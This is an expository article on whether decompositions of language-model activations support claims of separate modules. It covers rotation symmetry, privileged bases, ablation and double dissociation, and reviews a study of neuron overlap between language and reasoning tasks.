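# Decompositions of neural activations and claims that a model contains separate modules

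## What an activation decomposition says and what a module claim adds

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms those lists layer by layer. In a large language model, each list holds thousands of unlabeled numbers. Researchers who study how these models work internally therefore use a decomposition, which is a rule for rewriting each list as a sum of simpler parts, and try to give every part a meaning. The parts may be groups of neurons, flat slices through the space of possible lists, or thousands of learned directions that each respond to one topic. A recent example is the "J-space" that researchers reported in Anthropic's Claude models in July 2026.

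When researchers find that one set of directions in a network's activations carries grammar and another carries meaning, readers often conclude that the model has a grammar part and a meaning part. This moves from a coordinate claim, that a decomposition usefully describes or measures the activations, to a module claim, that the network consists of parts that do separate jobs. The first claim doesn't establish the second, just as locating every town in a country by latitude and longitude doesn't show that the country has provinces. The network may still have modules, and some decompositions pass tests that an arbitrary grid would fail.

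### Activations, neurons and directions

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token position. An activation is the vector the network computes at one layer for one position.

A transformer layer adds to the vector it receives, whereas a layer in older feed-forward networks replaces it. If h is the vector at some position and F is the function the layer computes, the new vector is h + F(h), so the final vector is the initial one plus the contributions of all the layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a communication channel, in which a layer reads the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, does a local computation, and writes the result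 back by adding it to the stream.

Attention layers move information between positions. The other layers, called MLPs or feed-forward layers, work on each position alone. An MLP multiplies the stream by a reading matrix R, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers separately, and multiplies by a writing matrix W. Those numbers in the middle are the neurons. A common choice for the nonlinear function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. (Some papers also use "neuron" or "unit" for a single coordinate of the residual stream. The two behave differently under rotation.)

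A direction is a vector of length one. A basis is a set of directions in which every activation has exactly one set of coordinates. In the standard basis, those coordinates are the numbers as the computer stores them. A subspace is the set of all vectors that can be made by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. A plane through the origin of a three-dimensional space is an example.

The two-dimensional activation h = (3, 1) can also be described along two new axes at 45 degrees to the old ones, the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) and the counter-diagonal (0.71, −0.71). Its coordinates on these axes are (2.83, 1.41). Moving 2.83 along the diagonal gives (2, 2), and moving 1.41 along the counter-diagonal gives (1, −1). These add up to (3, 1), so both descriptions are exact.

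When there are more directions than dimensions, the same activation can be described in more than one way. Such a set of directions is called an overcomplete dictionary, or frame. For example, if a dictionary contains the two standard axes and the diagonal, then (3, 1) is 3 of the first axis plus 1 of the second, or 2 of the first axis plus 1.41 of the diagonal. We need a further rule to choose between them. Choosing the smallest total of coefficients gives the second description (3.41 against 4), but another rule or dictionary would divide the same activation into different parts. Sparse autoencoders learn an overcomplete dictionary from data. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used them to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

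### A split always exists

A projection P is a matrix that keeps the part of an activation lying in some subspace and drops the rest. Write I for the matrix that changes nothing. Then for any activation h and any projection P,

h = Ph + (I − P)h.

In Ph + (h − Ph), the Ph terms cancel and leave h. If P projects onto the diagonal, (3, 1) splits into (2, 2) and (1, −1). The parts also add up to h for a projection onto any other direction. For example, projecting onto (0.6, 0.8) splits (3, 1) into (1.56, 2.08) and (1.44, −1.08).

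The identity holds for a trained network, a network with random weights, and a table of share prices, so splitting activations into a "reasoning component" and a remainder is no evidence about the network. Fitting the projection to data is not enough by itself, because a procedure such as principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a cloud of points varies most, returns directions for any cloud. The split becomes evidence only when P has some property that a random P of the same size lacks.

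### Which coordinates the architecture leaves open

One can rotate the residual stream inside the network without changing the function the network computes. This is a stronger result than "many descriptions exist". *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves it for a whole transformer and uses it to compress models. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (Thrash, Chen and Kolouri, 2026) gives the short version for one layer, as follows:

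Let Q be a rotation matrix (strictly an orthogonal matrix, which may also flip an axis), with inverse Qᵀ. The layer computes F(h) = Wσ(Rh), where h is the stream, R the reading weights, W the writing weights and σ the nonlinear step. We can replace h with Qh, R with RQᵀ and W with QW. The neurons then receive RQᵀQh = Rh, the same numbers as before. The layer writes QWσ(Rh) = QF(h), so the new stream is Qh + QF(h) = Q(h + F(h)), the old stream rotated. If we make the same change in every layer, rotate the table that turns tokens into initial vectors, and undo the rotation in the matrix that turns the last vector into word probabilities, every output stays the same.

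One condition concerns normalisation, the rescaling step that transformers apply before a layer reads the stream. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which depends only on the vector's length. Rotation preserves length, so the argument holds once any learned scale factors for individual coordinates have been moved into the reading weights. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and breaks the symmetry. Ashkboos and colleagues show that folding the subtraction and the scales into neighbouring weights converts a LayerNorm network into one that gives the same outputs and can be rotated.

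Two networks can therefore compute the same function even if no coordinate of one's residual stream matches any coordinate of the other's. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states this as a proposition for an idealised class of networks in which even changes of basis that stretch the axes are allowed. The input-output behaviour of such a model could not make "coordinate 512 of the stream" a natural part of it.

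Rotating the neurons, by contrast, generally changes the function, because the nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately. If a pair of ReLU neurons receives (3, −1), ReLU turns it into (3, 0). If the pair is first rotated onto the diagonal and counter-diagonal, its coordinates become (1.41, 2.83). Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −1) instead of (3, 0). In general, no adjustment of the surrounding linear weights can correct this. Reordering the neurons does preserve the function, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) notes in a proof about transformers with rotated inputs, but few other changes of coordinates do. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that a fixed function applied entry by entry commutes with every rotation only if it is linear. The proof concerns the update rules of training algorithms, but the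 same algebra applies to ReLU, which is not linear.

A basis is called privileged when the network's operations single it out in this way. Judging by the architecture alone, neuron activations have a privileged basis and the residual stream does not. An axis in a privileged basis is not necessarily meaningful, since many individual neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### Trained models and the standard axes

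In trained models, the standard axes of the residual stream differ somewhat from other axes, although the symmetry argument predicts that they shouldn't. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, by Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), starts from Tim Dettmers's observation that a few coordinates of large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. In their own 200-million-parameter model, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

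They measured the effect with kurtosis, a statistic for how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of one activation should look like draws from a bell curve, whose kurtosis is 3. The measured values were much higher. Randomly rotating the same activations lowered the kurtosis to almost exactly 3, so the heavy tails were specific to the standard axes.

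When the team rotated a trained model's weights as described above, the loss (the model's average prediction error) barely changed. They also trained new models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers, and these performed as well as the original, with a kurtosis near 3 in the stream. So the finished network does not rely on its standard axes, although training had favoured them. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, the usual training algorithm, caused this preference, because it rescales each weight's update separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. They said they had not proved this.

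Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred axes. Excess kurtosis, the amount above 3, passed 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with gradient descent. Adam needed about a sixteenth of the steps to reach the same loss, which explains why few people train with gradient descent. Singh's experiments isolate the mechanism inside attention layers, where certain pairs of weight matrices matter only through their product. Singh started with two transformers that differed by a rotation that cancels in that product, so they computed the same function. They remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first update, and by the end of training the products differed by 56 per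 cent.

Caples and Neuhaus call their result conclusive, and for a model of that size it is hard to dispute. At larger scale, Adam is probably not the only cause. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models of 1.4 billion parameters and found an excess kurtosis of 1,819 with Adam. It was still 361 when they used Muon, an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole, even for the embedding layers. It fell to 0.04 only when they also gave the normalisation layers a single scale factor instead of one per coordinate and added a learned projection next to the embeddings. Elhage and colleagues had removed the per-coordinate scales but kept Adam, and their outliers remained. Together, the results suggest that either source of axis-dependence, Adam or the per-coordinate scales, can produce outliers without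 the other.

A few huge coordinates would not show that ordinary axes carry anything in particular. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested more directly whether they do, using 12 language models from six families. They compared a small Pythia model with the others on 627 sentences. For each coordinate of one model, they found the single best-correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average was 0.27 on the standard axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference is tiny, but the standard axes matched better in all 12 pairs. Brain recordings of people reading the same sentences showed the same pattern, with the match falling after rotation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. A rotation optimised for matching did clearly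 better than the standard axes, which is why they are described as only "partially canonical".

De Varda and colleagues also distinguish two senses of "privileged". An axis may recur in independently trained systems, or it may line up with a property that people can name, such as sentiment or grammatical number. They find a little of both. Neither makes an axis a separate part of the network with its own function, but the results rule out the extreme position that single coordinates of the stream are completely arbitrary.

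### Ablation, patching and double dissociation

Getting from coordinates to parts requires interventions, and three of them recur throughout this literature.

Ablation removes the contribution of a neuron, direction or component and measures what the model can no longer do. For a subspace with projection P, it replaces the activation h with (I − P)h. A researcher might set one neuron's output to zero and count how often the model then fails to close a bracket. Many experiments substitute an average value instead, because later layers may never receive an exact zero in normal use.

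Activation patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input and observes the output. For example, one could run "The capital of Peru is", insert part of the activation from "The capital of Japan is", and see whether the answer changes from Lima to Tokyo. The patched activation is (I − P)h + Ph*, where h* comes from the other input. Unlike in the bare split, the choice of P matters here. With h = (3, 1) and h* = (0, 2), patching along the first standard axis gives (0, 1), while patching along the diagonal gives (2, 0). The rest of the network receives different vectors and may well respond differently.

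A double dissociation is a pair of ablations in which each impairs a task that the other spares. If removing A ruins addition but not rhyming, and removing B ruins rhyming but not addition, the two abilities depend on something different. The first result alone would not show this, because addition might be more fragile and fail first under any damage. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience and apply the test to subspaces of artificial networks.

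Model compression shows how much an intervention can add to a split. The SliceGPT method rotates the stream and deletes the directions along which activations vary least. Thrash and colleagues delete the same number of directions but choose them partly by how strongly a disturbance there changes the output. Both methods split the activation exactly, as h = Ph + (I − P)h. At a pruning rate of 30 per cent on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better) rose from 11.8 to 57.2 with the SliceGPT choice and to 30.1 with the other. In a separate check, Thrash and colleagues varied only the direction of the disturbance, keeping its size fixed, and the effect on the output still differed. An ablation result therefore needs a comparison with the removal of other directions, ideally with disturbances of equal size.

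### Five claims of rising strength

"The model has a separate part for X" can mean at least five things, each asking more of the network than the one before:

1. Information about X can be read along these coordinates.
2. The network uses that information.
3. An intervention can disrupt X and spare Y, and another can disrupt Y and spare X.
4. X and Y run on largely separate weights or components.
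5. The part that does X works without access to most of what the other parts represent.

A toy network illustrates the difference between an activation decomposition and a module claim. Two neurons write the numbers 3 and 1 into a two-dimensional stream, and the later layers must report the sum (4) and the difference (2).

The claim that a property can be read from activations is the weakest, because it concerns only what an observer can do. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. If the toy network had a third coordinate that held a copy of the sum, and every later weight on that coordinate were zero, a probe could read the sum from it perfectly even though the coordinate had no effect on the network's output. The correlations of de Varda and colleagues are evidence at this level because they show what can be matched to an axis, but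 not what the model does with it.

A model uses information only if changing that information changes the output. Deleting the idle third coordinate would not change the output, which shows that the model does not use it. Real models contain a good deal of nearly idle material. Ashkboos and colleagues removed up to 25 per cent of the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and kept 99 per cent of its performance on zero-shot tasks. But being used does not make something a module. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that in every model examined so far, a handful of coordinates carry values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. These values are largely the same for every input, and removing them can degrade the model. The network uses them as a constant offset for the attention layers, and they are not specific to any subject.

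A set of coordinates can be both readable and used in a network that has no separate parts. A module claim adds, first, that functions can be disrupted separately, which is functional modularity. The toy network shows a perfect double dissociation when directions are removed. Removing the diagonal direction from (3, 1) leaves (1, −1), so the sum becomes 0 and the difference is still 2. Removing the counter-diagonal leaves (2, 2), so the sum is still 4 and the difference becomes 0. But silencing either neuron spoils both answers, since (0, 1) gives 1 and −1, and (3, 0) gives 3 and 3. A researcher who looked only at neurons would conclude that the network is not modular. Saha and colleagues therefore argue against the common inference from unspecialised neurons to the absence of modules, and they and others search for rotations that expose the separable directions.

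The same example shows that a double dissociation may be easy to produce. If a network outputs two answers along different directions, a late enough intervention can always make each fail separately. A double dissociation is stronger evidence for separate modules when the intervention occurs in the middle of the computation and the damage persists through all the later steps.

Many people take "module" to mean a part with separate weights, which is structural modularity. The toy network lacks it, because both neurons are used for both tasks. Rotation symmetry limits how we can test for structural modularity. Suppose X uses only the first half of a network's residual coordinates and Y uses only the second half. Rotating the residual stream mixes the halves in every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing any output. The number of residual coordinates that two functions share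 therefore depends as much on the choice of axes as on the network. Counting shared neurons or attention heads is safer, because rotating the stream doesn't change any neuron's value, and it changes each head's output only by that rotation.

Encapsulation restricts what information a part uses. Suppose one group of neurons computes the grammar of a sentence and another computes whom "she" refers to, each with its own weights, but the second group reads the first group's results at every layer. The two groups would be separate but not encapsulated. This is the default in a transformer because every layer can read the whole stream at its position, and a part is encapsulated only if its reading weights ignore most of what is there. The order of the list is slightly loose here, because encapsulation doesn't require separate weights. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position,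 so two computations could share all their weights and exchange no information. A direct test of encapsulation is to hold a part's proper inputs fixed, patch in other values for everything else in the stream, and check whether what the part computes stays the same.

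## Separate sets of neurons for language and reasoning

The nonlinear step in an MLP layer fixes the axes of its neurons, so the number of neurons that two tasks share doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) counted shared neurons across 46 tasks and concluded that language and several kinds of reasoning use largely separate neurons in language models, much as they use separate regions in the human brain.

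In the human cortex, one network handles language and another, the multiple demand network, handles formal reasoning, including arithmetic, logic and reading computer code. Two more support reasoning about other people's minds and about how physical objects behave. Damage to the language regions of the left hemisphere can severely impair a person's language while leaving formal reasoning intact. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) argued from such evidence that models would also have to be modular to use language well in real life. Their examples of modular models were systems that engineers assemble from parts, such as a language model with a separate memory, and they conceded that a non-modular system could in principle behave the same way. Han and colleagues make a stronger claim, that ordinary training produces the division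 without anyone designing it.

### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ in one detail that changes the correct answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". An arithmetic pair might be "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Both prompts must have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one run has a counterpart in the other.

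Given such a pair, we want to know which neurons carry the difference through to the answer. Activation patching could settle this one neuron at a time, but the models in the study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons, and each neuron would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

1. Run the original prompt and record the activation of every neuron.
2. Run the alternative prompt and record them again.
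3. Compute the gradient for each neuron, which is the rate at which a small change in that neuron would change the lead of one answer over the other. (The lead is a difference in logits, the scores from which a model computes word probabilities.)
4. Multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient, and add up the results over all pairs in the task.

For neuron i, the score from one pair is

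score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient.

Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.4 to the lead of "are" over "is". Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. This estimates how much the lead would change if we swapped the neuron's activation between the two runs, assuming that the effect is proportional to the change in activation.

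Attribution patching on minimal pairs gives a neuron a score of zero if its gradient is zero or if its activation is the same in both runs. For example, a neuron that detects the plural but has no influence on the verb scores zero because its gradient is zero. The method would also give zero to a neuron that matters for every addition but is equally active whether a number is 15 or 16. This is a problem for claims about modules, because the method finds the neurons that carry the detail that determines the answer but can miss general machinery that several kinds of reasoning share.

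Han and colleagues computed the scores at the last token before the answer. For each task they kept the neurons with the highest positive scores, up to 0.1 per cent of all MLP neurons in the model.

### What the experiments found

The language domain has eight tasks, mostly on grammatical agreement, with others on plurals of invented words and names of categories. Formal reasoning has twenty: nine on arithmetic, four on logic, and seven on code and simple algorithms. In the nine physical tasks, the model judges, for example, whether a rubber duck floats or a lamp shade breaks. In the nine social tasks, it judges how someone feels, what they believe, or whether they acted appropriately. The six models range from 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the pairs in which it got both versions right, and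 used a task only if these made up at least 60 per cent of the task's pairs. Guessing would give 25 per cent.

The researchers measured the overlap between two tasks' sets of neurons with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The index averaged 12.9 per cent for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. This gap appeared in all six models and disappeared when the researchers shuffled the domain labels.

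They then paired each task, as a source, with every other task, as a target, which gave 2,070 ordered pairs. While running the model on the target task, they replaced the activations of the source task's top neurons with the values from the target's alternative prompt. If those neurons carry information that the target task needs, the swap pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when both tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

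The table gives the results of Han and colleagues by domain, with accuracy losses in percentage points.

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on the domain's other tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss from ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
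| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The separation is much clearer for language than for anything else. The ablation results for social reasoning show the same pattern as the others but aren't statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15 for the two directions).

Formal reasoning also has a large effect on the averages because its twenty tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the accuracy losses become 19.1 and 2.4 points, a ratio of about eight instead of ten. Eight of the nine arithmetic tasks are four kinds of problem, each written once in symbols and once in words, so it's not very surprising that they share neurons.

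The researchers ran a clustering algorithm on the overlaps alone, without the domain labels. It sorted the tasks into four groups, which matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Because the researchers fixed the number of groups at four, this is evidence that the four domains are good groups, but not that four is the right number. They also note that many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner, so assigning a task to a brain network is partly a hypothesis.

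This is still much more than an arbitrary grouping of neurons would produce. The pattern of overlaps was similar across models from four families, with an average rank correlation of 0.70. The interventions also used different tasks from those used to identify the neurons.

Han and colleagues suggest that training would produce such a division because it reduces interference. Predicting the next word of a detective novel can take grammar, deduction, guesses about motive and some physics all at once, and computations that share neurons may corrupt one another. Separate neurons would also let training improve one skill without overwriting another. Brains save energy when most neurons stay quiet, but language model training doesn't penalise active neurons, so energy can't explain the division in models. The interference proposal is plausible, though the experiments don't test it.

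### How separate the sets are

If the sets for two tasks were each a random 0.1 per cent of the neurons, a given neuron would have a one in a million chance of being in both sets and about a two in a thousand chance of being in at least one. The expected Jaccard index is therefore about 0.05 per cent. The actual overlap is 60 times that across domains and about 260 times that within domains.

For two sets of 2,000 neurons, an index of 12.9 per cent means about 460 shared neurons and 3.0 per cent means about 117, while chance would give 2. This random baseline is a little too low, because the top neurons sit mostly in the middle and late layers. But even if all of them came from one tenth of the network, chance would only give an index of about 0.5 per cent. So tasks from different domains share far more of their important neurons than unrelated sets would, and "largely distinct" is a fair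 description only in comparison with the overlap within domains.

Even within a domain, more than three quarters of a task's top neurons are missing from the top set of another typical task. If models had a formal reasoning module in the everyday sense, we might expect all formal tasks to share a core of neurons, with some extras for each task. The average overlap fits a looser arrangement equally well, in which each task has mostly its own neurons and shares more of them with similar tasks. The sharp cutoff must explain some of the missing overlap, since a neuron just below it counts as absent. Comparing the top neurons found from two halves of the same task's items would show how much.

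The cutoff also matters in another way, so Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with smaller and larger sets. In the table below, the overlaps are averages over all six models. The accuracy losses are for one of them, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, and are averaged with equal weight for each domain. The chance column is calculated from the size of the sets.

| Neurons selected per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Overlap by chance | Loss within domains | Loss across domains |
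|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The difference between domains remains significant at every cutoff, but it shrinks steadily as the cutoff rises. Han and colleagues explain that larger sets include weaker, less specialised neurons and also overlap more by chance. The effect of chance is small here. Chance overlap rises by about 2.5 points between the 0.1 and 5 per cent cutoffs, while the overlap across domains rises by more than 7. So specialisation is concentrated in a small group of top-ranked neurons, and several domains share a larger group ranked below them. An intervention strong enough to lower accuracy within a domain by 43 points also lowers it in the other domains by almost 17.

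The measured importance of a small set of neurons also depends on the type of ablation. Swapping in values from the alternative prompt both removes information and supplies misleading information. When the researchers instead set the same neurons to zero or to their average value in the Qwen model, accuracy on other tasks in the domain fell by only 1.5 to 8.5 points. Accuracy in other domains fell even less, so the difference between domains remains. But a model that loses only 6 points of formal reasoning accuracy without its "formal reasoning neurons" must do most of its formal reasoning with other parts of the network.

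The count also leaves out attention heads, which most of these tasks need, for instance to pass a distant noun's grammatical number to the verb. The four domains could rely on separate MLP neurons but share the same attention heads, which would make the system partly shared without changing the overlap figures. Attribution patching also works for heads, so testing this would take fairly little extra work.

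### Is it only subject matter?

Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. A network that represented only a prompt's topic might therefore produce the same four groups of tasks, even if it had no separate mechanisms for reasoning.

Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, an older model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a pair right 77 per cent of the time on the language tasks, but only 3 to 9 per cent of the time on the three kinds of reasoning. Those scores are far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, because the model tended to favour the same answer for both prompts. Tasks within a domain still overlapped 2.67 times as much as tasks across domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was barely distinguishable from chance. The researchers conclude that the finer division among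 kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can do the reasoning.

This helps their case, though perhaps less than they think. They describe the effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but the standardised effect sizes they give are 0.37 for GPT-2 and 0.68 or more for the large models, and the weakest large models have an overlap ratio of 3.5. GPT-2 small also has about 37,000 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1 per cent is just 37 neurons, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. A large model stopped early in training, before it could solve the problems, would be a cleaner comparison.

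The second control measures how similar the prompts are in meaning. The researchers clustered the tasks using four measures of similarity and compared the clusters with the four domains. Sentence embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence) matched the domains best of the four, scoring 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap. Simple word counts scored 0.12, and the Qwen model's own input vectors scored 0.04. In a regression, belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after controlling for each measure in turn, but the coefficient was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three. Meaning therefore seems to account for a fair share of the pattern, and a richer measure of meaning might account for more.

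All four measures compare only the prompts, so they can't rule out that tasks share neurons because their answers are similar. The attribution score depends on how far one answer leads another just before the model responds, so neurons that directly promote particular words should score well. Two arithmetic tasks might share neurons because both end in a number, and two emotion tasks because both end in a feeling. Similar answers can't fully explain the clustering, though, because it matched the domains well even though the formal domain also contains yes-or-no questions and snippets of code that return words like "win" or "apple". Giving every task in every domain the same two possible answers would show how much of the overlap comes from the answers.

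### Two earlier studies with more mixed results

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, divided tasks into two groups. Formal competence covers getting the form of language right, including word endings, syntax and word meanings. Functional competence covers using language to get things done, which takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. Han and colleagues summarize the study as finding some separation between the two, but they object that "functional" combines abilities that are separate in the brain. If their own numbers are right, combining them would make the separation between formal and functional tasks less clear, because two functional tasks would often come from different domains and share few neurons.

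AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method from brain imaging called a localizer, which presents two kinds of input, such as sentences and strings of made-up words, and identifies the units that respond more to one than to the other. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) reports that ablating the language units found this way significantly impaired performance on language tasks. According to Han and colleagues, the results were mixed when AlKhamissi's team extended the approach to reasoning.

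A difference in methods could explain this. A localizer selects units by how they respond, and a unit can respond strongly to a kind of input without affecting the output. Attribution patching also requires an effect on the answer. But reasoning may also be spread across more units than grammar is. The weak ablation results for social reasoning fit that explanation, as does the fact that the two studies that ablated neurons agree about language, while the doubtful cases are all kinds of reasoning.

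### Plaut's reading network

Neuropsychologists have argued for decades about whether separate deficits are evidence of separate parts in the brain. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes two patients with brain damage, CAV and PW. CAV could read 55 per cent of abstract words but only 36 per cent of concrete ones, while PW could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. One might infer that the brain has separate parts for abstract and concrete words, and that each patient had lost one of them.

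Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, reproduced the pattern by damaging an artificial network that had no such parts. Plaut and Shallice (1993) had built the network for *Deep dyslexia*, a study of a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as saying "ocean" for "river". The network learned to turn the spelling of 40 words into their meanings, and the meanings into pronunciations. According to Bullinaria, 32 letter units fed 10 hidden units, which fed 98 units that stood for features of meaning. The meaning units were also linked in a loop with 10 "clean-up" units, which could turn a roughly correct pattern of meaning into an exact one.

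The network lost mainly abstract words when Plaut removed connections between the letters and the hidden units, and mainly concrete words when he removed connections to the clean-up units. McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they got more help from the loop through the clean-up units and depended less on the direct route from the letters. Neither route was reserved for one category, since every word used both.

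McClelland and Lupyan also describe a single network that learns the past tenses of regular and irregular verbs. When they removed 80 per cent of its connections before training, it got 75 per cent of the regular verbs right and 22 per cent of the irregular ones. When they instead hid the regular ending in 60 per cent of cases, as if a child often failed to hear the "-ed", it got 38 per cent of the regular verbs right and 97 per cent of the irregular ones. Someone who saw only these scores would probably infer that there was one system for rules and another for exceptions.

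### What double dissociations prove

Bullinaria disputes that Plaut found a counterexample. He argues that Plaut's two damage sites contribute to the two kinds of word to different degrees, so damaging them has opposite effects, and that the remaining disagreement is about the word "module". But Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, point out that in Plaut's simulations random damage to either site could produce either deficit, although the usual deficit differed between the sites. They built a simpler network with no hidden layer and made 100 damaged copies for each site and level of damage. Cutting connections between letters and meanings usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words, so damage to a single set of connections could produce either deficit. Cutting connections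 among the meaning units hurt only concrete words.

Some of these cases have a statistical explanation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett also produced apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and argued that they were just the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage enough copies of a network at random, some will do unusually badly on one task and some on the other.

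The size of the network also matters. In simulations that Bullinaria ran with Nick Chater, small networks often showed convincing double dissociations, because a single unit could be important enough to act as a module by itself. With more hidden units, the double dissociations turned into single ones, but avoiding them took tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task required. Plaut's hidden layers had ten units. Bullinaria later got a double dissociation in a larger network by training it on irregular items about 30 times as often as on regular ones. Light damage then removed mostly the regular items and heavy damage mostly the irregular ones, so two simulated patients with different amounts of damage to the same system would have shown opposite deficits.

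Dunn and Kirsner showed in 1988 that the step from double dissociation to modules can't be justified in general, and returned to the question in *What Can We Infer from Double Dissociations?* (2003). Defenders of the method reply that a double dissociation is ordinary evidence and needs no special rule of inference, just as reaction times can favour one theory over another without proving either. On this view, separate modules would easily explain a double dissociation, but how much it counts for depends on how plausible the other explanations are in that case. Chater, who is more sceptical of the method, takes a similar position. He denies that double dissociation is a reliable general principle for discovering cognitive structure, and asks researchers to judge each case on its merits, together with any other evidence. That seems right, so the objections have to be checked against the language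 model results one by one.

### How far the objection reaches

The statistical objections barely apply to Han and colleagues' results. They averaged over all 2,070 pairs of tasks, whereas a study of individual patients may have to search for a few striking cases. The patterns of damage were also similar across the six models. Their smallest model has more than a million MLP neurons, so small-network artefacts are unlikely. Bullinaria's exception requires different amounts of damage, but each ablation in the main experiment changed the same share of the neurons.

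Plaut's central point, which is harder to dismiss, is that two kinds of task can depend to different degrees on different parts of one system, so interventions on those parts will produce opposite deficits. The three kinds of reasoning seem to fit this pattern. The top neurons for physical tasks have a Jaccard overlap of 12.7 per cent with one another and 4.7 per cent with those for tasks from other domains. The corresponding accuracy losses are 16.0 and 4.1 points. These are differences of degree, and a single reasoning system with uneven specialisation could produce them.

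For language the objection is weaker, because Han and colleagues counted shared components directly, which a lesion study of patients does not do. In Plaut's network every word passed through the same ten hidden units. In the language models, a typical grammar task shares only about 2 per cent of its top neurons with a typical reasoning task, and ablating the top neurons for one kind of task lowers scores on the other by less than half a point. For the most important MLP neurons, this is good evidence for functional modularity and some evidence for structural modularity.

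It's less clear what this separate set of neurons does. The reasoning problems are mostly written in English, so if the model needed its "language neurons" to understand sentences, ablating them should ruin its performance on the reasoning tasks too. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons in the early layers parse the input and pass the result on to the reasoning systems, but the tiny losses on reasoning tasks are evidence against this. A simpler explanation is that the method selects neurons that carry details of grammar to the next word, since most of the minimal pairs for language depend on such details, such as whether a word is singular or plural. The answer to a sum or a question about a sinking chain rarely depends on them. In the one example of longer output that the researchers give, a model with its language neurons set to zero made errors of syntax and word form when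 explaining a heat-damaged rubber band but got the physics right, so the neurons it used to understand the question were apparently not among those ablated.

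## Subspaces found by rotating the activations

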